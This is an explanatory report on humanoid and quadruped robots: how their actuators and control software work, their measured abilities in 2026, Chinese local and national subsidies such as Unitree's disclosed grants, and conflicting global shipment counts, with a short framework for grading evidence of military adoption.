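# Humanoid robot industrial policy and the military risks of embodied AI

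## What are humanoid and quadruped robots, and what can they do now?

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, usually with two arms and two legs, although some makers also count models with a human-like torso on a wheeled base. A quadruped robot walks on four legs, and most people call it a robot dog. Both are examples of embodied AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Humanoid Robots* (2024), a background paper for congressional staff, American and Chinese firms lead the development of humanoids, and the recent gains in autonomy come from advances in AI. Governments, above all China's, are now paying to build this industry, and several armed forces are testing the robots.

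### How the machines work

Each joint of a legged robot needs an actuator, which combines the motor, gearing and electronics that move it. The Go2, a robot dog from the Chinese maker Unitree, has twelve motors, three per leg. Unitree's G1 humanoid has at least 23, and its leg motors must be stronger because balancing on two legs takes more work than standing on four. These counts come from the newsletter Understanding AI, which bought a Go2 for $4,017 and looked into why it cost so little.

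The gears are part of the answer. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and a gearbox reduces the speed to increase the force. On Spot, a larger robot dog that the American firm Boston Dynamics sells from about $75,000, some leg motors turn 51 times for each turn of the joint. This makes movement precise and powerful, but the gearboxes are expensive and the leg is stiff, so it yields little when it hits something and the contact barely affects the motor. Unitree uses bigger motors with a ratio of 6.33 to 1, which makes the legs springier, the gearbox cheaper and the design easier to simulate. Software makes up for the lost precision with constant small corrections.

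Battery life limits how long these robots can operate. A writer for Understanding AI walked the Go2 two miles to an office in Washington, mostly downhill, and it arrived with charge left. On the way home, uphill and at 30°C, the battery fell to 5% and the internal temperature rose to 84°C. The robot collapsed within sight of the front door.

A robot has to sense its own position and movement as well as its surroundings to stay upright and find its way. Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, can be equipped with depth cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a unit that measures tilt and acceleration, and encoders that track the position and speed of each joint, according to *Agility Digits humanoid robots fetch and carry bins*. Some newer humanoids also have cameras in their palms and touch sensors in their fingertips.

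A robot has to correct its balance many times a second, which is too fast for a human operator. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the California company Figure, describes in unusual detail how one maker handles these corrections. Figure splits control into three layers that run at different speeds. The lowest is a small neural network that reads the state of every joint and the motion of the body, and sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. Figure trained this network entirely in simulation, running more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. The network learned by trial and error to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement while keeping its balance. The engineers varied the simulated conditions between environments; developers typically vary friction and weight. A network that keeps its balance under all the variants has a good chance of doing so on a real floor.

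A second network runs 200 times a second and converts camera images, touch and joint readings into a target position for every joint, down to the fingers. A slower model gives it a goal, based on the scene and an instruction such as "Carry the bowls to the counter". Engineers call systems that turn images and words into movement vision-language-action models. Google DeepMind originated them, according to *Embodied AI*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Chinese firms such as AgiBot and Galbot are developing their own. The main constraint on these models is training data. Nobody has a stock of recorded touch and motion comparable to the internet text used to train language models, so developers use simulation, videos of people and halls full of practising robots.

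### Scripted, steered or autonomous

A robot can move impressively with little autonomy. In scripted motion, the robot replays joint movements that engineers worked out beforehand, with some correction for balance. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely over a link that an adversary may be able to jam or take over. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task using its own sensor readings while a person watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, it completes the task without supervision. One robot can combine these modes. For example, a humanoid may keep its own balance while a person in a motion-capture suit moves its arms.

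China has its own five-level standard for grading humanoid intelligence. The China Institute of Electronics released it in May 2025, and a Beijing robot centre led the drafting (China Daily, 2025). The lowest level covers simple pre-programmed actions, and the third covers "conditional autonomy" (Robotics and Automation News, 2026).

A robot that navigated by itself won the Beijing humanoid half-marathon in April 2026, although a remote-controlled robot crossed the line first, CGTN (2026) reported. Both were from the Chinese company Honor. The remote-controlled robot finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled entrants by 1.2, which raised its time to about 58 minutes. The autonomous robot finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. A spectator at the roadside could hardly have told which of the two was remote-controlled.

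It is even harder to tell from video how a robot is being controlled, because balance corrections look much the same in every mode and the operator stands out of shot. Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, writes that staged clips of backflips and dancing usually rely on a person with a remote control or a pre-programmed routine. MERICS concludes the same about the Chinese kickboxing demonstrations. Even when a robot is autonomous, video can overstate its abilities. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, filmed in a scene arranged to avoid trouble and sped up in editing.

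Robot makers mostly don't label their videos to show whether the robot is acting autonomously. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a small website's count of ten videos from robot makers, found three with a statement that the robot was autonomous, all of them Figure's. One had a partial label, five had none, and the site could not check the last. A robot's human shape can also mislead viewers. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, says in Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that a dancing robot arm merely looks cool, while a humanoid doing the same dance invites misleading assumptions about what else it can do. A useful demonstration therefore includes how the robot was controlled, how many attempts it made, and some evidence that the setting was new to it.

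### Abilities in late 2026

Running has improved fastest. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58. It had won the same event a year earlier in 21.50 seconds (Yang, 2026, *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games*). The winning time over 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds (Beijing government, 2026, *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude*). Unitree claims a top speed of 12.66 metres a second for a new humanoid, based on a company video described in Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump*.

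AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several sprinters, including the champion, ran into a padded barrier after the finish line. Sparks flew, staff brought fire extinguishers, and almost all the runners left on stretchers. Scott Walter, who analyses robotics for an investment fund, told Live Science (*Faster than Usain Bolt?*, 2026) that the builders had removed wrists, hands and other joints to save weight, and that the machines "could only accelerate in a straight line". The record-setting sprinters could not have picked up a parcel. The Games also included practical events, such as charging three cars within 30 minutes, and more than 40% of all events required autonomy.

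Working robots carry modest loads. MERICS reports that Kepler's K2, which does simple logistics jobs in Chinese factories, carries up to 30 kg, and Boston Dynamics says its electric Atlas humanoid can carry 50 kg. Agility's Digit moves baskets of about 11 kg in two four-hour shifts a day at a South Carolina plant of the German parts maker Schaeffler, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. A robot can recharge or swap with another during a shift, so the shift length doesn't establish how long the battery lasts. Agility's newest generation charges faster and works longer between charges, Black reports.

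Humanoid robots are much better at walking than at using their hands. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1 through ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted the task in ten new scenes. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, including every attempt to fit a part from a conveyor onto a cart. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and none finished a laundry episode with anything in the washing machine.

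Results on real hardware are similar, and they are changing month by month. The robotics company XDOF has language models operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 tries at each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41.2%, up from its predecessor's 19.6% two months earlier, and it tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, which no earlier model had done, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks of another real-robot benchmark, the top language model fully finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. It also calculates that the rate would reach nine in ten within a year if the pace since September held. That extrapolates a year ahead from only three months of data, but even the slower two-year trend would raise the rate to about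 a quarter.

Models trained specifically for robots do better in familiar settings. In September, Figure reported that its humanoids had completed the whole task in 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the tasks were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Without the company's dataset of human behaviour, the rate was 9% (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

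Long tasks are hard partly because each additional action is another chance to fail. In Figure's four-minute demonstration video for Helix 02, a robot empties and reloads a dishwasher in 61 separate actions. If each action had an independent 99% chance of success and the robot could never recover from a mistake, it would complete the whole task with probability 0.99^61, or about 54%. To reach 95%, each action would have to succeed about 99.92% of the time. A robot that can recover from errors, as Figure says its system has begun to do, could reach the same overall success rate with less reliable actions.

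Factories avoid the problem by keeping the chain of steps short. BMW Group reports that the Figure 02 humanoid spent ten months of 2025 at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, positioning sheet metal parts for welding in ten-hour weekday shifts, and supported the production of more than 30,000 cars. Figure reports a placement accuracy above 99% and a cycle time of 84 seconds, according to Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility*. A ten-hour shift holds about 430 such cycles, so an error rate just under 1% could still mean several misplaced parts a day. IIoT World reports that AgiBot's G2 ran for 140 continuous hours on an electronics line with 99.9% success.

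In a Chinese trial described in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the sewing technology company Aitu reports a 97% success rate for separating pieces of fabric, but only for one product category and one type of fabric. Its general manager says the robots cannot run a whole production flow without people. Agility's Digit robot also needs people to set it up at Schaeffler, where Agility's engineers map the building and configure the pickup point, the drop-off point and the type of object before it starts work.

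People are usually faster than the robots, but one robot in Xinhua's account taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, as saying that factory humanoids are "only half as efficient as humans". A BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that the Spartanburg robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026). In the same article, General Motors' product chief says hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are".

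In late 2026, a legged robot can run faster than any human on a prepared track and repeat one narrow task for whole shifts with few errors. In an unfamiliar room with unfamiliar objects, it fails about as often as it succeeds.

### Dual use, autonomous weapons and the rungs of evidence

A technology is dual-use when it can serve both civilian and military purposes. Most of the technology described in this section is dual-use, because a robot can use the same actuators, batteries and balance software to carry a basket of bearings or a soldier's pack. The term describes potential uses, so it doesn't imply that any army has adopted the technology or that legs would be useful in combat.

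An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Even a crude wheeled machine can meet this definition, but a robot dog that finds its own way across rubble does not if a soldier aims and fires its gun remotely.

Claims about military robots run together things that differ a great deal in weight. The evidence in the following sections sits on one of four rungs:

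1. Stated interest: an official, an officer, a military journal or a company describes a use or announces a plan.
2. Test: an armed force tries out a machine, in a trial or an exercise.
3. Purchase: an armed force signs a contract or pays for machines.
4. Deployment: a unit uses the machines in its regular work or in combat.

Evidence that a robot has reached one rung does not show that it has reached the next. Footage of a robot dog carrying a rifle in an exercise is evidence of a test, and an army may buy a handful of machines only to test them. In civilian industry, New Market Pitch's tracker treats the American chipmaker Texas Instruments' purchase of UBTech humanoids for its semiconductor plants as well documented, but finds no data on any productive work the robots have done there. A robot's rung also doesn't show how it is controlled, since an army can deploy a robot that a soldier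 steers at every step.

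## How do governments subsidise humanoid robots?

Most Chinese public support for humanoid robots comes from provinces, cities and city districts. The central government sets targets, certifies promising firms and presses the companies it owns to try the robots. The total is hard to count because each local government pays for different things under different rules.

### National targets, 2023 to 2026

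China supported industrial robots for years before humanoids became a priority. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes a 2021 plan that funded research to replace foreign components and a 2023 "Robot+" plan that pushed ten sectors, including farming, logistics and health, to adopt Chinese robots.

In November 2023, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued a guiding opinion specifically for humanoid robots, *人形机器人创新发展指导意见*. The ministry expected humanoids to be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric vehicles. Its goals for 2025 were batch production, breakthroughs in the robots' "brain", "cerebellum" and limbs, two or three companies with global influence, and two or three industrial clusters. Its goals for 2027 were a secure supply chain and an industry that ranked with the most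 advanced in the world.

None of these targets specifies a number of robots, and officials could argue over whether China has met most of them. MIIT had published no formal assessment of the 2025 targets, according to Sun and Nye's *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Batch production had clearly begun, though. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) puts China's 2025 shipments at 14,400 humanoids.

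MIIT's guiding opinion has no budget. The ministry promised more investment, named a national manufacturing fund as a way to draw in private capital, and offered to help leading firms list on the stock market. It also encouraged local governments to write policies suited to their own conditions, and they have since done much of the spending.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030 and gives the industry higher priority. Sun and Nye report that it lists embodied AI and humanoid robots among the "new tracks" for future industries. Embodied AI is one of the plan period's six top-priority future industries, according to China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment*.

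In June 2026 MIIT went further and set quotas. Together with the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees the central government's companies, it ordered ten provinces and province-level cities to put robots into real workplaces by the end of the year. Each province or city must select at least 20 sites, according to China Policy, and each participating central state firm at least ten. At every site the user forms a consortium with a robot maker or service provider and with suppliers of AI models and components. The user or an outside body then measures the success rate, efficiency gain, safety and economics. Work plans were due by 30 June and final reports by 30 November.

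News reports, such as Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026), often describe the goal as 10,000 humanoids at work. The official wording is weaker. According to Economic Information Daily's *两部门启动实景实训行动 人形机器人产业规模化应用加速落地* (2026), the goal is more than 100 high-value applications and the *capacity* to deploy robots on a scale of ten thousand. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) also uses "deployment capacity" in English. Officials could therefore declare success with far fewer than 10,000 robots in use.

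The robots don't all have to be humanoids. The directive's reporting form, the Beijing Municipal Government's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, has boxes for legged and wheeled humanoids, quadrupeds and other types. Shanghai's application form, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训申报书模版*, also covers both humanoids and quadrupeds.

The form's sample entry suggests what MIIT considers a useful job. In a battery factory, workers plug high-voltage test connectors into battery packs by hand and risk electric arcs. A robot that replaces them must place each plug to within half a millimetre, take no more than 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The sample target is ten robots by November. If each of the 200 sites required of the ten provinces and cities took ten robots, they would hold 2,000 in total. The other 8,000 would have to come from state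 firms and from copying the successful sites elsewhere. By comparison, MIIT expects China to make more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

In its explanation of the directive in China Electronics News, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* (2026), MIIT leaves it to provincial departments and central state firms to support the work with special funds and rewards. MIIT and SASAC offer strong performers preference in later policies, standards and projects, but do not specify an amount of funding.

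### The instruments

Much of the support depends on certification under MIIT's system, which ranks small and medium-sized firms in three tiers. The lowest tier is for "innovative" firms at local level, and the second is for "specialised and sophisticated" firms recognised by provinces. The top tier is for national "little giants", which have mastered a technology that fills a gap in China's supply chains. Unitree is in the top tier. According to Sun and Nye, certified firms get cash rewards, tax relief, cheaper bank credit, priority in government purchasing and an advantage when they apply for research grants.

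Tax relief grows with a company's own activity, so officials don't have to choose projects. Unitree pays a reduced rate of corporate income tax and receives refunds of value-added tax. It also uses a "super-deduction", which lets a firm subtract more than it actually spent on research from its taxable profit. Suppose a profitable firm spends RMB 10 million on research, may deduct that sum twice, and pays tax at 15%. The second deduction saves it RMB 1.5 million. (A dollar is worth about seven yuan, or RMB 7.)

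Grants usually refund part of a cost up to a ceiling. Shanghai's Minhang district, for example, refunds up to 30% of what companies spend on research to develop joints, sensors, chips and other core parts, to a maximum of RMB 30 million (Minhang District Economic Commission, *闵行区推进具身智能产业创新发展的若干政策措施*, 2026). It pays only once the product is on sale. A company that spends RMB 100 million can get the full RMB 30 million, but the cap means that one that spends RMB 200 million can recover at most 15% of its cost.

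Compute vouchers work similarly. Developers need a lot of computing power to train robot models, and a voucher covers part of the cost of renting it. Minhang pays up to 30% of the bill, capped at RMB 5 million a year, so at the full rate a firm reaches the cap when it spends about RMB 17 million. The table gives some of the published terms, including measures that Shanghai announced in July 2026 (China Electronics News, 2026).

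| Government | What it supports | Maximum support | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Renting computing power | 50% of the cost, up to RMB 30 million for certain research institutions | Sun and Nye |
| Beijing | Interest on loans for strategic projects above RMB 1 billion | RMB 50 million a year for three years | Sun and Nye |
| Beijing | First trial or first use of a robot | RMB 500,000 per product, RMB 2 million per firm | Sun and Nye |
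| Shanghai | A research and development project | About $7.3 million | Sun and Nye |
| Shanghai | Use of embodied-AI robots in factories | RMB 10 million | China Electronics News |
| Shanghai | First-of-kind equipment improved with AI | RMB 20 million | China Electronics News |
| Minhang district | Research on core parts | 30% of the cost, up to RMB 30 million | Minhang District Economic Commission |
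| Minhang district | Buying or renting computing power | 30% of the cost, up to RMB 5 million a year | Minhang District Economic Commission |

These are ceilings. They show what a firm could receive under each heading, and a city may pay out much less.

State equity involves larger sums. A city-controlled fund buys shares in a young company and holds them for years, which Chinese officials call "patient capital". State investors put nearly $120 million into the Shanghai humanoid maker Fourier Intelligence, according to Sun and Nye. A fund owned by the city of Hefei joined a $200 million round for LimX Dynamics. The state may get its money back with a profit, so the subsidy is the difference between the terms it accepts and those a private investor would demand, and nobody publishes that difference.

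Other measures reduce the cost to the buyer. MERICS reports that some provinces and cities offer discounts on humanoids or pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects. The June directive also promotes local trials of robot insurance, as well as leases and pay-per-use contracts that let a factory try a robot without buying it.

A 30% discount would leave most humanoids too expensive for factory work. MERICS gives an average price of RMB 300,000 to 500,000 and cites a Chinese brokerage that puts the commercially viable price at RMB 160,000. The brokerage assumes that a robot replaces one worker costing RMB 80,000 a year and pays for itself in two years. With 30% off, the average robot would still cost RMB 210,000 to 350,000. A city would have to cover 47% to 68% of the full price to bring it down to RMB 160,000. A robot that works at half a person's speed would be worth only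 RMB 80,000, unless it worked two shifts. Some small models are already cheap, such as Unitree's G1 at about €11,650, but they can't necessarily do a worker's job.

State-owned companies can help robot makers without a subsidy budget by buying their robots and opening workplaces to them. In February 2026, firms under the central government formed an embodied-AI consortium with private companies, universities and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026). SASAC guided its formation. When a state firm buys a robot that does little useful work, the cost appears in the firm's accounts as an ordinary purchase.

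Governments also provide shared facilities. Xinhua reports that by the end of June 2026 China had opened more than 70 training grounds and had more than 40 others planned or under construction. At these sites, robots practise tasks and people in motion-capture suits record movements for the robots to learn. The founder of a Hangzhou robot firm told Xinhua that training data for a single application used to cost a company tens of millions of yuan, but that a firm can now find everything it needs at the city's national pilot base.

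### Four cities

Beijing offers the densest set of programmes. According to Sun and Nye, a humanoid firm there with "little giant" status can use more than a dozen policy tools from one municipal bureau, whose director also heads the city's defence industry office. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's plan for 2025 to 2027, *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）*, aims for at least 50 core companies, 50 mass-produced products, 100 large-scale applications and more than 10,000 robots. The city asks state firms in car inspection, electronics, welding and coal mining to open their sites first, and relies on municipal AI and robotics funds to attract private money.

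The Shougang Fund, which Beijing's city government set up with a state-owned steel group, is one of the city's largest state investors. It invested early in the humanoid maker Galbot, which had raised about $800 million from all its investors by late 2025. Beijing also helps with production through a test platform at its humanoid innovation centre. The platform, launched in January 2026, has full production lines and had already made 1,000 robots, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Welcomes Its First Pilot-Scale Test Platform for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

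Shanghai focuses more on large research grants and industrial customers. Its plan for 2025 to 2028 adds compute vouchers, and districts such as Minhang top up the city's support with their own schemes. A state investment company in Shanghai also backs AgiBot, one of China's leading humanoid makers.

Shenzhen already has a dense network of component suppliers, and its districts run many of the subsidy schemes. A dedicated bureau in Longgang administers five programmes for AI and robotics firms, and Futian began a robotics cluster programme in January 2026. Shenzhen recorded 44 investment deals in embodied AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 40 in Beijing, 38 in Shanghai and 24 in Hangzhou.

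Hangzhou, where Unitree is based, focuses on helping companies go public. Its financial regulator published a list of 315 firms to prepare for listing in 2025. State funds invest in such firms before they list, as they did in a $73 million round for Deep Robotics, which makes robot dogs. One investor in that round was a Beijing robotics fund, so the cities sometimes invest in each other's companies while competing to attract them.

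### What Unitree received

Unitree applied to list in Shanghai in March 2026 and had to disclose some of its public support. Sun and Nye found in the prospectus that the company received RMB 32 million in direct government grants between 2022 and September 2025, and RMB 76 million in tax incentives in the first nine months of 2025.

The two figures cover different periods, so each needs its own revenue figure. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives revenue of RMB 123 million for 2022, 159 million for 2023 and 392 million for 2024. An unofficial translation of the filing by saranormous (2026) gives RMB 1,167 million for the first nine months of 2025. The calculation is:

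- Grants: 32 ÷ (123 + 159 + 392 + 1,167) = 32 ÷ 1,841, or about 1.7% of revenue.
- Tax incentives: 76 ÷ 1,167, or about 6.5% of revenue.

Grants and tax relief together came to at most RMB 108 million, or 9.3% of Unitree's revenue, in the first nine months of 2025. This upper limit assumes that Unitree received all of its grants in that period.

Direct support on this scale explains little of why Unitree's robot dogs are so much cheaper than Boston Dynamics' Spot. The simpler gearboxes and cheaper design described earlier probably matter much more.

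The same support is larger relative to profit. Unitree's net income for the nine months was RMB 105 million, according to Caixin's *Unitree Robotics Files for $608 Million STAR Market IPO* (2026), so the tax incentives equalled 72% of it. One-off items had reduced that income. Without them, profit was about RMB 430 million, and the tax incentives equalled about 18% of it. Unitree would have made money without either kind of support, although it had made a loss in 2022.

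The prospectus figures cover grants and tax relief, but not state equity, discounts to customers, purchases by state firms and public universities, or the free use of training grounds. They also exclude subsidies to Unitree's suppliers, which may reach the company as cheaper motors and batteries. Some of the support they do count isn't specific to robots, because firms in many industries can claim deductions for research. The figures come from the company itself, and Unitree Robotics' *招股说明书* (2026) carries the standard notice that China's securities regulator and the exchange don't guarantee the accuracy of the information.

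Access to the stock market may be worth more to Unitree than its grants. The company sought to raise RMB 4.2 billion, about 39 times its disclosed grants and tax relief combined. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that the listing committee approved the application in 73 days, after a preliminary review. The money comes from investors, but the government influences which companies can raise it and how quickly.

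### The headline totals

Accounts of Chinese support often cite much larger figures, most commonly $137 billion, $26 billion and $20 billion. The $137 billion figure is RMB 1 trillion converted to dollars. MERICS traces that sum to a national venture capital fund and three regional funds, which are to invest it over 20 years in robotics and other emerging technologies. That averages RMB 50 billion a year for all of these technologies. If robots of every kind received a tenth, they would get RMB 5 billion a year, or roughly $700 million.

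The trillion figure is partly a forecast. When China's planning agency announced the national fund in March 2025, it said it expected the fund to attract that sum in local and private capital. The figure therefore combines public and private money. Most of it has not yet been spent, and much of it will go to other industries.

Reuters reported in May 2025 that China had allocated more than $20 billion to humanoids within a year. That figure is more likely the announced size of funds, some of which can also invest in other technologies, than the amount spent. According to Sun and Nye, public and private investors together put just over RMB 30 billion (about $4.2 billion) into embodied AI in the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, they would invest about $17 billion in a year, less than the $20 billion attributed to the state alone.

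The same caution applies to the $26 billion figure and to any other total that adds up announcements. The Shougang Fund manages around RMB 100 billion, but Galbot is only one of nearly 1,000 projects it has invested in over more than a decade. The $7.3 billion in Shanghai's plan is the size the city wants its embodied-AI industry to exceed by 2027, not a sum it has promised to pay. A sound estimate would have to start from actual payments by cities, districts and funds, exclude money for other technologies, and count equity separately because the state may recover it.

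### The bubble warning and the case for subsidy

In November 2025 a representative of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said that an overcrowded humanoid market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research, MERICS reports. The agency counted about 150 Chinese companies making humanoids. Newspapers treated the remarks as an official warning of a bubble.

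Subsidies can worsen the problem the agency described. Each city wants its own robot cluster, so each has a reason to keep local firms in business and to build facilities that other cities already have. MERICS describes many companies that are using up their cash in a price war. The training grounds are similarly wasteful. CAICT's *具身智能训练场研究报告* (2026), a study by a state research institute and two partners, found that many of them train robots on the same tasks, produce limited data and lack a lasting business model. Gasgoo's *Two government agencies move to accelerate humanoid robot development* (2026) adds that the grounds collect data in incompatible forms, so one developer often can't use another's.

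Training data also provides the best argument for public money. A robot company that records thousands of hours of work bears the whole cost, while its rivals would benefit if it shared the results. Firms therefore tend to collect too little and keep it to themselves. China Electronics News reported that an official in Guizhou, a province that subsidises data collection, put China's usable stock at only 500,000 hours, when commercial robots need tens of millions. Gasgoo describes a shortfall of at least a hundredfold, which no single company could afford to close. This argument supports subsidies for data that many firms can use, but gives little support to discounts on finished robots.

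Supporters also argue that early orders help an industry learn. Wei Kai, who heads CAICT's AI institute, expects the June directive to create demand for Chinese motors, gearboxes and sensors and to speed up their improvement. Supporters cite electric cars as a precedent. MERICS recounts that state-supported Chinese firms first learned to make cheap vehicles and then became strong competitors abroad. But electric cars could already do what buyers needed, whereas most humanoids can't yet do a full range of factory work. Early orders will therefore help the industry only if the robots improve quickly enough with practice.

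The June directive is partly a response to this uncertainty. It requires measured results from real workplaces, and it includes warnings and exit routes for applications that fail. Shao Hao, who runs the robotics laboratory at the phone maker Vivo, told Tian that the aim is to move the industry from demonstrations to tasks (*China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI into industry*). But the officials who report the results also want preference in future projects, which gives them a reason to report success. Independent figures on how long the robots stay in use after November would be better evidence than the number of sites.

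MIIT is also trying to bring order to the market through common standards. In August it proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including methods for grading what they can do. MERICS expects the ministry's standards committee may push weaker firms out. Local governments would still have reasons to protect their own companies.

### Other governments

South Korea's approach is the closest to China's. A 2008 law on intelligent robots requires the government to draw up a basic plan every five years. In the fourth plan, from January 2024, the government aims for more than 3 trillion won (about $2.2 billion) of public and private investment by 2030 and a million robots in use. In April 2025 the industry ministry formed the K-Humanoid Alliance, which brings together robot makers, AI developers and universities. The ministry hopes for more than 1 trillion won of public and private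 investment in humanoids by 2030, and for a shared AI model for robots by 2028. Like the Chinese totals, these sums are planned amounts that combine state and company money.

Japan has had a national robot strategy since 2015. Its New Robot Strategy sought to promote projects worth about 100 billion yen, mainly in manufacturing, services, care, farming and construction. The government's Moonshot research programme aims to develop robots that learn by themselves and act alongside people by 2050. Neither programme is specifically about humanoids.

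The European Union supports robotics mainly through wider research and AI programmes. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, the European Commission set out to mobilise about €1 billion for the use of AI across many sectors, including robotics. The money comes largely from existing programmes.

The United States had no national robotics strategy at the end of 2025, although its robotics industry was asking for one. In 2011 the federal National Robotics Initiative began funding academic research on robots that work with people. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the federal government invest in new manufacturing technologies and talk with industry about supply-chain problems in robot and drone production. The plan set no budget for robots and no target for how many the country should make or use.

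## How many robots are made, and who buys them?

Robot makers shipped between about 13,000 and 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, depending on the estimate, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. By most estimates, Chinese companies shipped at least 85% of the total. The figures come from market research firms, banks, trade bodies and the makers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) warns that many of the estimates rest on numbers that the companies report. Two estimates that agree may therefore share a source.

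### Counts for 2025 and 2026

MERICS puts China's production in 2025 at 12,800 humanoids, about 90% of the global total. That implies a world total of:

12,800 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 14,200

If "about 90%" means anywhere from 85% to 95%, the total is between roughly 13,500 and 15,100 robots, and makers outside China built between 700 and 2,300 of them. MERICS describes the 12,800 figure as production, but the two news articles it cites are about shipments.

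The market research firms' totals for 2025 vary more widely. Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments, according to TechNode (2026), while IDC (2026) puts shipments above 18,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* counts 16,000 installations rather than shipments. IDC puts Chinese makers' share of shipments at 95%, while the bank Barclays puts it at around 85%, according to Fortune (2026).

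Four sources give different counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, more than 97% of them from Chinese makers (TechNode (2026)). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026)). A Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, more than any of the three firms counted worldwide (ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026)).

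Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year past 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

| Period | Number | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 12,800 | Production in China | MERICS |
| 2025 | About 13,000 | Shipments worldwide | Omdia, in TechNode |
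| 2025 | 16,000 | Installations worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| 2025 | Over 18,000 | Shipments worldwide | IDC |
| First half of 2026 | About 19,100 | Shipments worldwide | Smart Analytics Global, in TechNode |
| First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| First half of 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments worldwide | IDC, in TechNode |
| First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers | Industry alliance, in ChinaTechNews |
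| Third quarter of 2026 | Over 16,000 | Shipments worldwide | Counterpoint, in Vedomosti |
| January to September 2026 | Over 38,000 | Shipments worldwide | Counterpoint, in Vedomosti |

### Why the counts differ

Robot counts depend on whether they measure orders, production, deliveries or booked sales. For 2025, Unitree says it produced more than 6,500 humanoids, delivered more than 5,500 to end customers and had orders for more than it delivered. Its prospectus lists sales of 5,215, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Other filed figures support the lower number. China Daily reports sales of 5,632 humanoids over three years and Gasgoo reports 415 for the first two, which leaves about 5,200 for the third. Deliveries and sales may differ because a company can deliver a robot in December and book the sale in January. Omdia had put Unitree's shipments at 4,200 before the company released its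 own figure.

Sales are a better measure of how many robots exist than production capacity or targets. UBTech raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S factory humanoids to 5,000, but it sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of the year. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025) estimates that Unitree makes about 200 Go2 robot dogs a day in peak season, which would be 73,000 a year at that rate. Unitree sold an average of 66 quadrupeds a day across all models in the first nine months of 2025.

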